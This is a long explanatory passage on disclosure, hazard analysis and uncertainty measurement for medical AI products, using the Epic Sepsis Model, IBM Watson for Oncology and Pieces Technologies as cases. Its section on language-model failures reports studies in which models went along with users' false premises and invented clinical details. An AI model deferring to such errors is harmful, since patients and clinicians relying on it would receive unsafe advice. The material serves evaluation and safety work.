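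The Epic Sepsis Model is a penalised logistic regression, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. This is the same kind of formula as the Deterioration Index, with a penalty during training that keeps the weights small. Outsiders could have worked through a patient's score if the model had not been kept secret, though Hackstadt's *Beyond Explainability* calls it a black box whose predictions nobody could explain. Epic told Jercich that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. The University of Michigan's hospital was a customer, but researchers there complained that the model was opaque.

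Those researchers, led by Andrew Wong, published an independent test in June 2021. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and that sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to develop sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

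The model also added little to what clinicians were already doing. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, but 660 of the 843 patients got antibiotics in time anyway, so an alert might have helped the other 183. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, about 680 did not get antibiotics in time.

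Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had counted patients whose hospitals billed for sepsis, and billing practices vary. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will notice sepsis, but the hospital wants to find the cases they have not noticed.

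Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital and calculated the AUC three times, each time removing more of the later scores:

| Scores included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
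| Only scores before clinicians first ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

Before clinicians suspected sepsis, the model did no better than chance. Its inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. Hospitals also have less data on a patient early in a stay, which explains part of the drop in performance. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders as inputs, and its AUC also fell, though by less (from 0.60 to 0.51).

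Epic replied that the alert threshold in the 2021 study was too low for most doctors and nurses and produced extra false alarms. But Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. The threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where use of the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because other changes in care could have caused the reduction.

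Hospitals may also have had a financial reason to use the model. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises an investigation by the news outlet STAT, which found in July 2021 that Epic gave financial incentives to health systems using its algorithms. A buyer who took the model's popularity as a sign of quality would have wanted to know about these incentives.

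Epic released a second version in 2022 and has said that work on it began in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis based on signs of infection and organ failure. The new version replaces the logistic regression with boosted trees, which are much harder to interpret, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data.

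Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, and it beat version 1 in all of them. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, with the scores hidden from clinicians. The table puts their results beside earlier ones, including those from nine hospitals in the review by Patel and colleagues:

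| Version | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic's own figures | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | University of Michigan, 2021 | 0.63 |
| 1 | Nine hospitals | 0.54–0.72 |
| 1 | Four health systems, 2026 | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Epic's own figures | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Four health systems, 2026 | 0.82–0.92 |
| 2 | Mass General Brigham, by definition of sepsis | 0.85–0.94 |

The tests used different definitions of sepsis, so small differences between rows mean little. This time, Epic's figures were close to what outsiders found. Version 2 is also better at spotting sepsis before doctors do. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores recorded before clinicians' first orders for sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they excluded scores recorded after the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

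The new figures also exclude patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour. Wong and colleagues left them out because, on Epic's advice, they ignored scores from that hour if a routine blood count was not yet available, as those scores are unreliable. The excluded patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught only about 42% of all cases. False alarms are also still common: at that threshold, between 13 and 26% of the patients flagged in the four systems had sepsis.

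Fuller disclosure could have exposed the problems with version 1 much earlier. If Epic had published its definition of sepsis and how the model performed before treatment began, hospitals could have seen that the AUC did not measure early warning. If it had published the weights, researchers could have tested the model on old records without being customers. The 2021 study criticizes an "underbelly of confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents". Five years later, Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for the company's version 2 figures.

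But disclosure works only if buyers act on it. Epic's brief for version 1 listed medication orders among the inputs, a clue that the model's predictions might reflect doctors' decisions, and hospitals switched it on anyway. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1. Each hospital also still needs to test models locally. When Patel and colleagues' review appeared in 2026, Epic told TechTarget that it already advises customers to do this (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*).

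### IBM Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology cited published research to support the cancer treatments it recommended. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York helped train it, and hospitals in several countries adopted it.

In July 2018, STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by Watson for Oncology. According to the documents, the program had learned from a small number of hypothetical patients rather than from real patients' records. It learned to recommend the treatments that Memorial Sloan Kettering's specialists preferred for the hypothetical patients.

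Invented cases can help teach a program about rare situations, but they show only what a doctor would have prescribed. Unlike real records, they can't show whether the patient recovered, relapsed or had a bad reaction to a drug. Testing the program by how often it agrees with the same doctors has the same weakness. A high score would show that it had learned their preferences, even if another treatment worked better or their preferred drug was unavailable in the buyer's country.

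Hackstadt describes a case in which Watson recommended a chemotherapy drug used only when cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, although the patient's cancer had not. Watson also cited a study showing that the drug worked. An oncologist would probably notice the mistake, but the citation might reassure a less experienced doctor. To catch the error, that doctor would have to check whether the patients in the study had the same stage of disease.

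If IBM had told buyers that the training patients were invented and said whose preferences the program had learned, a hospital in Copenhagen would have had a good reason to compare the program's advice with Danish practice first. Publishing the unsafe recommendations would have warned doctors which kinds of cases to check. Neither step would have improved the advice, because that required records of real patients and a study of how they fared.

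It was also unclear who should have caught the errors. IBM built Watson, Memorial Sloan Kettering helped train it, and other hospitals used it on their own patients. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) cites Watson and the Epic Sepsis Model as examples of an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody is clearly responsible for checking, monitoring and correcting a product. IBM sold much of its Watson Health business to an investment firm in 2022.

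### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' hospital stays and other clinical notes. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, and the company said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company's advertising put the software's "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and its "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading statement produced by a language model. These limits are equal, so a reader could not tell from the figures how critical errors differed from severe ones.

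The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Under a September 2024 settlement, Pieces must either explain clearly in its advertising what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The agreement lasts five years, but the attorney general can end it after one if Pieces asks. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces said the settlement was not financial.

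Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly" it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the rate was right, and the settlement does not prove that the software was unsafe.

Even so, a rate this low is very hard to demonstrate. Suppose that reviewers check n randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. If the true rate were p, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the vendor needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

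(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p

To support a claimed severe error rate of 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. A vendor could have another program do most of the checking, but would then have to measure how many errors that program misses.

The claim also depends on what the vendor counts. If one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, about 54 of the 5.4 million summaries would contain one. But if the rate is per sentence and each summary has 20 sentences, there could be about 1,080 severe errors. Someone has to decide which errors are severe. A hallucination rate also may not include omissions, such as a summary that leaves out a drug allergy.

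The definitions that the settlement requires would help buyers with these questions, and Pieces might have avoided the dispute if it had published them from the start. But a clear definition does not show that the number is right, so a hospital also needs the metrics to be audited. The settlement lets the company choose between defining its metrics and having them audited.

Clinicians may use a vendor's stated error rate to decide how carefully to read a draft. Pieces advertised that its product wrote notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", which could encourage them to check less. A more modest claim would be easier to verify. If two doctors independently checked 3,000 randomly chosen summaries against the patients' records and found no severe errors, the vendor could say that the rate of severe errors was probably below 1 in 1,000. It could also publish the doctors' definition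 of a severe error and every lesser error they found.

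## Defining the intended use and finding failure modes before release

A vendor cannot disclose failures it has not found. Finding them starts with defining the intended use precisely, so the vendor knows which patients, equipment and decisions to test.

### Writing an intended use that excludes things

"Helps clinicians assess skin lesions" is a poor statement of intended use because it doesn't specify which patients, lesions or cameras the product is meant for. It covers a child's birthmark, a dark streak under a toenail and a photo a patient takes at home with an old phone, whether or not the vendor has tested any of them.

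FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists what vendors should tell the agency about a device, including who will use it and with what training, where they will use it, which inputs and equipment it accepts, and how much of the work it automates compared with current care. If a hospital can change the alert threshold, the vendor should also say who may do so and how users will know the current setting. The guidance is not binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finalising it was among the FDA's top priorities for the coming year.

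For the skin-lesion tool, the vendor might write:

| | For | Not for | How the tool can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with a mole or mark on the skin | Children; marks under nails or inside the mouth | Date of birth in the record; the user selects the body site |
| Input | One photograph from a listed phone and lens | Other cameras; photographs of printed pictures | Camera details in the image file, which miss some cases |
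| Setting | General practices | Home use; specialist clinics | Staff login |
| Decision | Whether to refer a patient to a dermatologist | Dismissing a mole that already worries the doctor | It cannot tell |

Makers of self-driving cars do something similar when they define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The term comes from standard J3016, published by the engineering body SAE International. If a driverless taxi's domain excludes heavy snow, the taxi has to detect heavy snow when it meets it and stop safely.

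A medical product also needs a stated boundary and a way to recognise cases outside it, but it often has less information to do this with than a car does. The skin-lesion tool can read a date of birth, but it can't detect when a doctor is using a low score to dismiss a suspicious mole, so the vendor has to rely on training and warnings, which users can ignore.

The vendor should record the reason for each exclusion. A doctor learns more from "We tested nails and the tool missed half the melanomas" than from "we have no data on nails". The vendor also should not use exclusions to avoid work. A vendor that excluded dark skin because it had few photographs of it would leave out many of the patients a general practice sees.

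For a language model, the intended use should also cover what the product may do with its answer. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, summarised in Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), grades risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. A vendor could therefore write that its product summarises antibiotic guidelines but does not choose a dose or place an order. According to Covington, the FDA has not yet said how much evidence it would expect at each level of risk.

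### Listing the hazards

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A team that follows it lists each hazard, meaning a possible source of harm, then works out what could cause a hazardous situation, in which a patient is exposed to the hazard, and what harm could follow. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. If the risk is too high, the team adds a control, checks that it works and has not created a new hazard, and records the remaining risk.

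The standard also ranks controls by preference. The team should first try to eliminate the danger through the product's design, then add protective measures, and only then use warnings and training.

Many teams combine ISO 14971 with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering method in which they ask how and why each step of a process could fail, and with what effect. FMEA alone is too narrow, because a product can cause harm when nothing has failed. A tool with a sensitivity of 90% misses one melanoma in ten even when it works as its vendor promised. In its draft guidance, the FDA tells vendors to look for hazards in "both normal and fault conditions".

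AAMI 34971, from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. It concentrates on risks from data management, bias, data storage and security, overtrust, and systems that keep adapting after release (Barbella, 2023). It also has tables of example hazards, harms and controls, according to GlobalSpec's *Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971 to Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A team can use the tables as a first draft of its own list.

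In June 2026 ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, its own companion to ISO 14971. It builds on the AAMI document and adds no new process or requirements to ISO 14971, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). But it does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026). The vendor of a note-drafting tool can still follow ISO 14971 but has to compile much of the hazard list itself.

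### One row of the list

Blurred photographs would make one row of the skin-lesion tool's list. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool gives a melanoma a low score |
| Cause | The camera moved and the photograph is blurred |
| Hazardous situation | The doctor relies on the score and does not refer the patient |
| Harm | The cancer spreads before anyone diagnoses it |
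| Control | A gate rejects blurred photographs and asks for another |
| Remaining risk | About 0.24 extra missed melanomas a year |

Suppose that practices send the tool 10,000 photographs a year, 4% of them blurred, and that 2% of photographs show a melanoma whether blurred or not. Blur cuts the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 60%. The number of extra melanomas it misses each year is

10,000 × 0.04 × 0.02 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 2.4

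A gate that catches 90% of blurred photographs prevents 0.9 × 2.4, or about 2.2, of these misses a year, provided staff replace every rejected photograph with a sharp one. The remaining 0.24 a year is about one missed melanoma every four years.

The 9,600 sharp photographs include 192 melanomas, and at 90% sensitivity the tool misses about 19 of them. That is far more than it misses because of blur, so misses in sharp photographs need their own row.

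The gate can also do harm. It rejects photographs of 7.2 melanomas a year, and without the gate the tool would catch 4.3 of these from the blurred photographs. If busy staff retake only half the rejected photographs, the tool catches 3.2 of the 7.2. The gate helps only if staff retake more than two-thirds of them, or if a doctor examines every mole that the tool could not score. The vendor should count retakes during testing and tell users that a rejected photograph does not mean the mole is harmless.

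### Looking for failures nobody imagined

A team's list of hazards contains only the ones it thought of. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to look for those it missed. The auditors define the product's intended use and intended effect on care, map the risks with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), and collect the documents, data and earlier test results. They then test the product and decide what to change.

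Either a hospital or a vendor can run such an audit. Liu and colleagues say that auditors rarely need the model's code, because they get most of the benefit from submitting new cases and seeing the outputs. A vendor can therefore keep its weights secret and still allow an audit.

#### Reading the errors

Auditors start by examining every known error for what the cases have in common. In one audit of a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays, the overall error rate was 2.5%. The auditor noticed that hips with abnormal bones or joints, such as those affected by Paget's disease, appeared repeatedly among the errors. After labelling all such hips in the data, the auditor found an error rate of 50% among them. The system also missed fractures that were obvious to a person.

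Doctors' experience is a poor guide to where such errors will be. Liu and colleagues report that 60 to 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception. For example, a radiologist who finds one abnormality becomes less likely to spot another. Software doesn't search less thoroughly after a first finding, so it tends to make mistakes on different cases.

#### Subgroups and other hospitals

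The vendor should also calculate its results separately for different groups of patients, types of equipment and hospitals. Liu and colleagues reproduce figures for a system that detects diabetic eye disease and was tested on ten sets of patients. Its specificity ranged from 73.3% to 92.2%, which is equivalent to between 267 and 78 false alarms per 1,000 healthy people.

Some groups do not appear in any table of patient characteristics, so somebody has to label them. For the skin-lesion tool, these might include pink melanomas, tattooed skin and moles partly covered by hair. Labelling is slow, so the team can use its hazard list to decide which groups to label first.

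Small groups give unreliable results. If the tool finds 18 of 20 melanomas in one group, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 70% to 97%. Testing many groups also makes chance findings likely. If a team runs 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the probability that at least one looks significant by luck alone is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A poor subgroup result is therefore a reason to collect more cases, and a good result based on 20 melanomas doesn't prove that the tool is safe for that group.

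The FDA's draft guidance recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data. Liu and colleagues show why with brain scans from four sources. Before the scans were processed to make them comparable, the largest differences were between sites. If one hospital had supplied most of the ill patients, a network could have scored well by recognising that hospital's scans.

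#### Damaged inputs

The vendor can take photographs that the tool scores correctly, then blur, darken, crop or compress them a little at a time until the tool fails. This shows how much of each change the tool tolerates, which the vendor needs to know before setting the gate. For a risk score, the vendor can delete a blood test result or enter a weight in pounds as if it were in kilograms. Artificial blur can differ from the blur caused by a shaking hand, so the vendor should also collect real bad photographs.

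#### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not part of the disease. The FDA's draft guidance gives the example of melanoma photographs that include a ruler. If doctors mostly measure the moles that worry them, a network can learn to treat a ruler as a sign of melanoma. Surgeons' ink marks on the skin can mislead it in the same way.

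Liu and colleagues describe a model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 in images with a chest drain and 0.77 in images without one. A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model was much less accurate for the untreated patients it could have helped than for those whom doctors had already diagnosed.

Like the asthma rule, a shortcut can pass an ordinary accuracy test. The vendor can look for one by comparing results with and without the suspected clue, as in the chest-drain example, or by changing only the clue, such as by adding a ruler to a photograph or removing one. If the score changes, the network is using the ruler. DeGrave and colleagues altered X-rays in a similar way and found that the letters marking left and right and the position of a patient's shoulders could mislead a model for detecting COVID-19.

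Liu and colleagues count a correct answer as an error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed method, because the same method is likely to produce wrong answers later. A vendor that finds its tool relying on rulers in images as a shortcut should therefore fix the problem even if the tool's accuracy is excellent.

#### Acting on what the tests find

The vendor can retrain the model with more examples of the cases it gets wrong, change the alarm threshold, add a control or narrow the intended use. In the hip-fracture audit, the proposed response was to monitor patients with deformed hips and exclude them if further cases confirmed the problem. Such an exclusion works only if staff can recognise these patients before the software reads the X-ray. Liu and colleagues warn that repeated exclusions could create a two-tier service, in which some groups receive worse care.

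### How language-model products fail

A language model can fail in all these ways and in several others. *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (Revesai and Mushiri, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of invented or wrong statement. A model may give a false fact, cite a guideline that does not exist or miscalculate a dose. It may also give advice that is right for most patients but wrong for the patient in question, such as a standard dose for someone with failing kidneys. A reviewer who checks only whether each sentence is true in general will miss this last kind of error.

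The measured rates below come from 2025, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how often a current product will fail.

Note-drafting tools can leave things out as well as invent them. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians check 450 draft notes against transcripts of the consultations:

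| | Invented sentences | Omitted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |

Invented sentences were more likely than omitted ones to be major errors, but there were over three times as many major omissions as major inventions. The figures pool 18 versions of the software, some much better than others.

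A hallucination rate depends on the unit counted, as with the rates that Pieces Technologies advertised. Revesai and Mushiri define it as the share of a system's outputs that contain a hallucination, while Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% is a share of sentences. If each of the 191 hallucinated sentences had been in a different note, 42% of the notes would have contained one. A vendor should state the rate both per output and per sentence.

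Models also tend to accept a user's mistakes. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one made-up test, sign or disease. Six models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50 to 82% of their answers. Prompting the models to use only validated information cut the average from 66% to 44%.

A model may comply with a request based on a false claim even when it has the information to recognize the error. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked five models to write messages based on a false difference between two names for the same drug. One request was to tell people to take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol because Tylenol had new side effects. Some of the models complied every time, though they could match the two names correctly. A vendor can test a clinical product for this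 failure by adding a wrong diagnosis, a wrong dose or a confident "I'm sure it's viral" to questions the model answers well.

Agents are language-model systems that carry out a series of steps, such as looking up a test result, calculating a dose and drafting an order. An agent can query the wrong database, misread the reply, lose track of a patient's allergy or act on an earlier error before anyone notices it. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 300 tasks in a simulated health record, and the best model completed about 70% of them.

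Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, its probability of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. At 98% per step, that is 67% for a 20-step task. The formula is only a rough guide, because real agents sometimes catch their own mistakes, but it shows why the vendor should record and check every step. Checking only the final answer would miss cases where the agent opened the wrong patient's record before reaching the right answer.

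### How the work goes wrong

#### Made-up severity scores

FMEA teams often rank risks by a risk priority number, usually the product of scores for severity, frequency and how hard the failure is to detect. The hip-fracture audit scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4. It left out detection because staff could not easily detect most of the failures, so their detection scores would have been nearly the same.

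These scores are ranks, so multiplying them can give misleading results. A failure that could kill a patient but happens at most once in six months (4 × 1) gets the same total as a trivial failure that happens several times a day (1 × 4). The scores can also understate what a control achieves. On the audit's scale, the blur gate would probably halve the total by cutting the frequency score from 2 to 1, although it prevents 90% of the extra misses.

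Liu and colleagues say that the number is "not a measure of safety" and that teams should not set a cut-off for acceptable risk. The number can help a team decide what to look at first. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the team needs estimates such as 2.4 missed melanomas a year, with the supporting data and a range that reflects the uncertainty. Where there are no data, "unknown" is a better entry than a guessed score.

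#### A list that nobody updates

Many teams finish their list of failure modes for the regulator and never open it again, but new ones can appear after release. A new phone can sharpen photographs automatically, or a practice can start using the tool on patients the vendor never considered. ISO 14971 requires vendors to keep collecting information after release, and the new companion document also covers retraining and monitoring, according to BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2*.

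A vendor that builds on another company's language model also faces the risk that the supplier will change the model. Covington reports that the FDA has asked for comments on how vendors should detect and respond to such updates. A vendor could have its contract specify the model version, and rerun all its failure tests before accepting a new one. It should add each failure that users report to its list of failure modes and create a test for it.

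#### Tests only on the vendor's own data

If a vendor splits one hospital's photographs into a training set and a test set, both sets will reflect the same cameras, photographic habits and rulers, so a tool that uses these as shortcuts can still pass the test. Using several hospitals does not help if each hospital's photographs appear in both sets. The vendor should keep some hospitals out of development altogether and keep their data away from the people building the model. If developers adjust the model each time it fails on the held-out hospitals, those hospitals gradually become training data and the vendor needs new ones.

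#### Human review as the control for everything

The easiest entry to write in the control column is "the clinician reviews the output". It requires no work from the vendor, and some lists repeat it in every row. In ISO 14971's order of preference, it usually counts as a warning, which is the weakest kind of control.

Review works well only when the reviewer makes different mistakes from the software. Revesai and Mushiri use the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard has holes and harm occurs when the holes line up. Suppose the skin-lesion tool misses 10% of melanomas and doctors miss 20%. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss the same 2% of melanomas. But if the tool misses only pale melanomas that doctors also overlook, they both miss the same 10%, and the review catches none of the melanomas the tool missed. Automation bias makes this worse, because a doctor who sees a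 low score may look less carefully.

Revesai and Mushiri measure automation bias by comparing how often clinicians accept the same kind of recommendation from AI and from a colleague. If they accept 90% from the AI and 75% from the colleague, the index is (0.90 − 0.75) / 0.75, or 0.2. The index measures extra trust in the AI, but it doesn't measure whether clinicians catch the AI's errors.

A more direct test is to put known errors into a simulated clinic and count how many the clinicians catch in the time they normally have. If they catch 30%, the vendor should use that rate in the risk calculation and look for a stronger control.

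## Measuring the uncertainty of scores and classifications

The vendor learns how often the skin-lesion tool is wrong by testing it before release. A doctor also needs to know how far to trust the score for an individual patient. A melanoma score of 30% is useful only if about 30% of the moles that get it turn out to be melanomas. The vendor can check this, and can also have the tool list several possible diagnoses instead of one. These methods suit products that produce a number or choose from a fixed list, but language models write free text and need other methods.

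### Two kinds of uncertainty

Two moles can look identical in a photograph although only one is a melanoma. No model given only the photograph can tell them apart, however much training data the vendor collects. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and other information, such as a biopsy, can resolve it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data. If the vendor trained the tool on only a dozen melanomas from the soles of the feet, a different dozen might have produced quite different scores.

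*Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* gives examples of two kinds of uncertainty. Its model uses blood tests to estimate the probability that a person is sensitised to allergens. For people with middling levels of the antibody IgE and a normal count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, the probability was 44.3%, because some people with those results are sensitised and others are not. The estimate for people with low IgE and a very high eosinophil count was much less certain because it was based on only 36 participants.

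A vendor can measure epistemic uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws patients at random from the training data, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has a new dataset of the original size. It then rebuilds the model on the new dataset and calculates a given patient's risk. After a thousand or more repeats, the middle 95% of that patient's risk estimates form an uncertainty interval.

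In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) used this method on two models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built both the same way, one on data from 40,830 patients and the other on data from 500 of those patients. For one patient, the smaller model gave a risk of 24% with an interval from about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only the 24% would not know that the model could hardly distinguish a fairly low risk from a very high one.

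The interval can also show which patients a model serves badly. Riley and colleagues cite a model predicting emergency care after chemotherapy that was more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups.

An estimate can be wrong even when its interval is narrow. The rebuilt models all learn from the same data, so if every photograph in that data came from one camera, the models could give similar estimates for photographs from another camera and all be wrong.

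### Calibration

A tool is well calibrated if the event it predicts happens in a share p of the cases to which it gives a probability p. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) uses weather forecasts as an example. If a forecaster gives a 70 to 80% chance of rain on 50 days and it rains on 38 of them (76%), the forecasts are well calibrated. If it rains on only 20, they are badly calibrated.

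The vendor of the skin-lesion tool can run the same check by grouping lesions with similar scores. These invented results are for 10,000 lesions, of which 200 are melanomas:

| Score | Lesions | Average score | Melanomas | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 9,200 | 0.5% | 46 | 0.5% |
| 5–20% | 500 | 10% | 40 | 8% |
| 20–50% | 200 | 35% | 44 | 22% |
| Over 50% | 100 | 80% | 70 | 70% |

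The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises such a table in one number. It is the average gap between the stated and observed figures, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |observed frequency − average score|

The average error here is 0.92 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.13 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0046, or less than half a percentage point. It is this small because 92% of the lesions are in the lowest group, where the tool is accurate. But in the 20–50% group, where a doctor might hesitate, the scores are 13 points too high.

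The ECE also depends on how the vendor groups the lesions. If half the lesions in a group score too high and the other half score too low, the errors cancel out. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) therefore advises reporting the ECE with a calibration plot (also called a reliability diagram).

A good plot also shows how much data supports each part of the curve. Riley and colleagues give an example from a test of a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the true risk was probably between 25% and 45%, so the model underestimated their risk. For a predicted risk of 80%, the interval ran from 78% to 100%.

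Calibration alone is not enough. A tool that gave every lesion a score of 2% would be perfectly calibrated in a practice where 2% of lesions are melanomas, but it would be useless for deciding whom to refer. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends always reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition.

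### Recalibration

If a tool's scores are consistently too high or too low, the vendor can correct them without retraining the model. To do this, the vendor needs cases with known diagnoses that it did not use for training.

One common method is temperature scaling. A network calculates a raw score z before converting it to a probability, and the vendor divides z by a number T chosen to fit the held-out cases:

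p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

If T is above 1, every probability moves towards 50%. In the table, a T of about 1.64 would lower a score of 80% to the correct 70%. But it would raise a score of 35% to 41%, further from the observed 22%.

Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling but needs more data, because it estimates many numbers instead of one. It replaces the scores with observed frequencies, adjusted so that a higher score never gets a lower probability. In the table, this would turn 10% into 8%, 35% into 22% and 80% into 70%. Neither method makes the tool better at telling melanomas from harmless moles, since neither reverses the order of any two scores.

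Recalibration may not make up for a poor choice of model. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (Huang and Razavian, 2026) compared seven large image networks on photographs of the retina, tissue slides and chest X-rays. Temperature scaling, a recalibration method, sometimes helped, but the networks that started out worse calibrated generally remained worse.

The correction also applies only to patients like those in the held-out data. Suppose that a score of 8% is correct in a general practice where 2% of lesions are melanomas, and that a specialist clinic, where 20% are, starts using the tool. If melanomas and harmless moles look the same in both places, the odds change in proportion to the odds of the disease:

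new odds = old odds × (0.20 / 0.80) / (0.02 / 0.98)

The odds rise about twelvefold, so a lesion with a score of 8% now has a 52% chance of being a melanoma.

Poor recordings can also make calibrated probabilities unreliable. Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, from 25-second recordings by a wearable light sensor. Recalibration on other people's recordings reduced the ECE from 0.087 to 0.059. Bench then added random noise to the test recordings. With the recalibrated probabilities and a threshold of 50%, false alarms rose from 409 to 3,746 among the 9,580 recordings without atrial fibrillation, or from 4% to 39%. The noise was artificial, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how real devices perform. A vendor should still repeat its calibration check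 on the worst recordings or photographs it expects to accept.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a list of possible diagnoses, called a prediction set. The vendor chooses how often the set should contain the true diagnosis, such as 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set actually contains it.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. Suppose that the skin-lesion tool gives a probability to each of several diagnoses. For 90% coverage, the vendor:

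1. collects 99 photographs with known diagnoses that it did not use for training
2. gives each photograph a score of 1 minus the probability that the tool gave to the true diagnosis, so a melanoma that the tool rated as 70% likely to be a melanoma scores 0.30
3. sorts the scores and finds the 90th smallest, which in this example is 0.80
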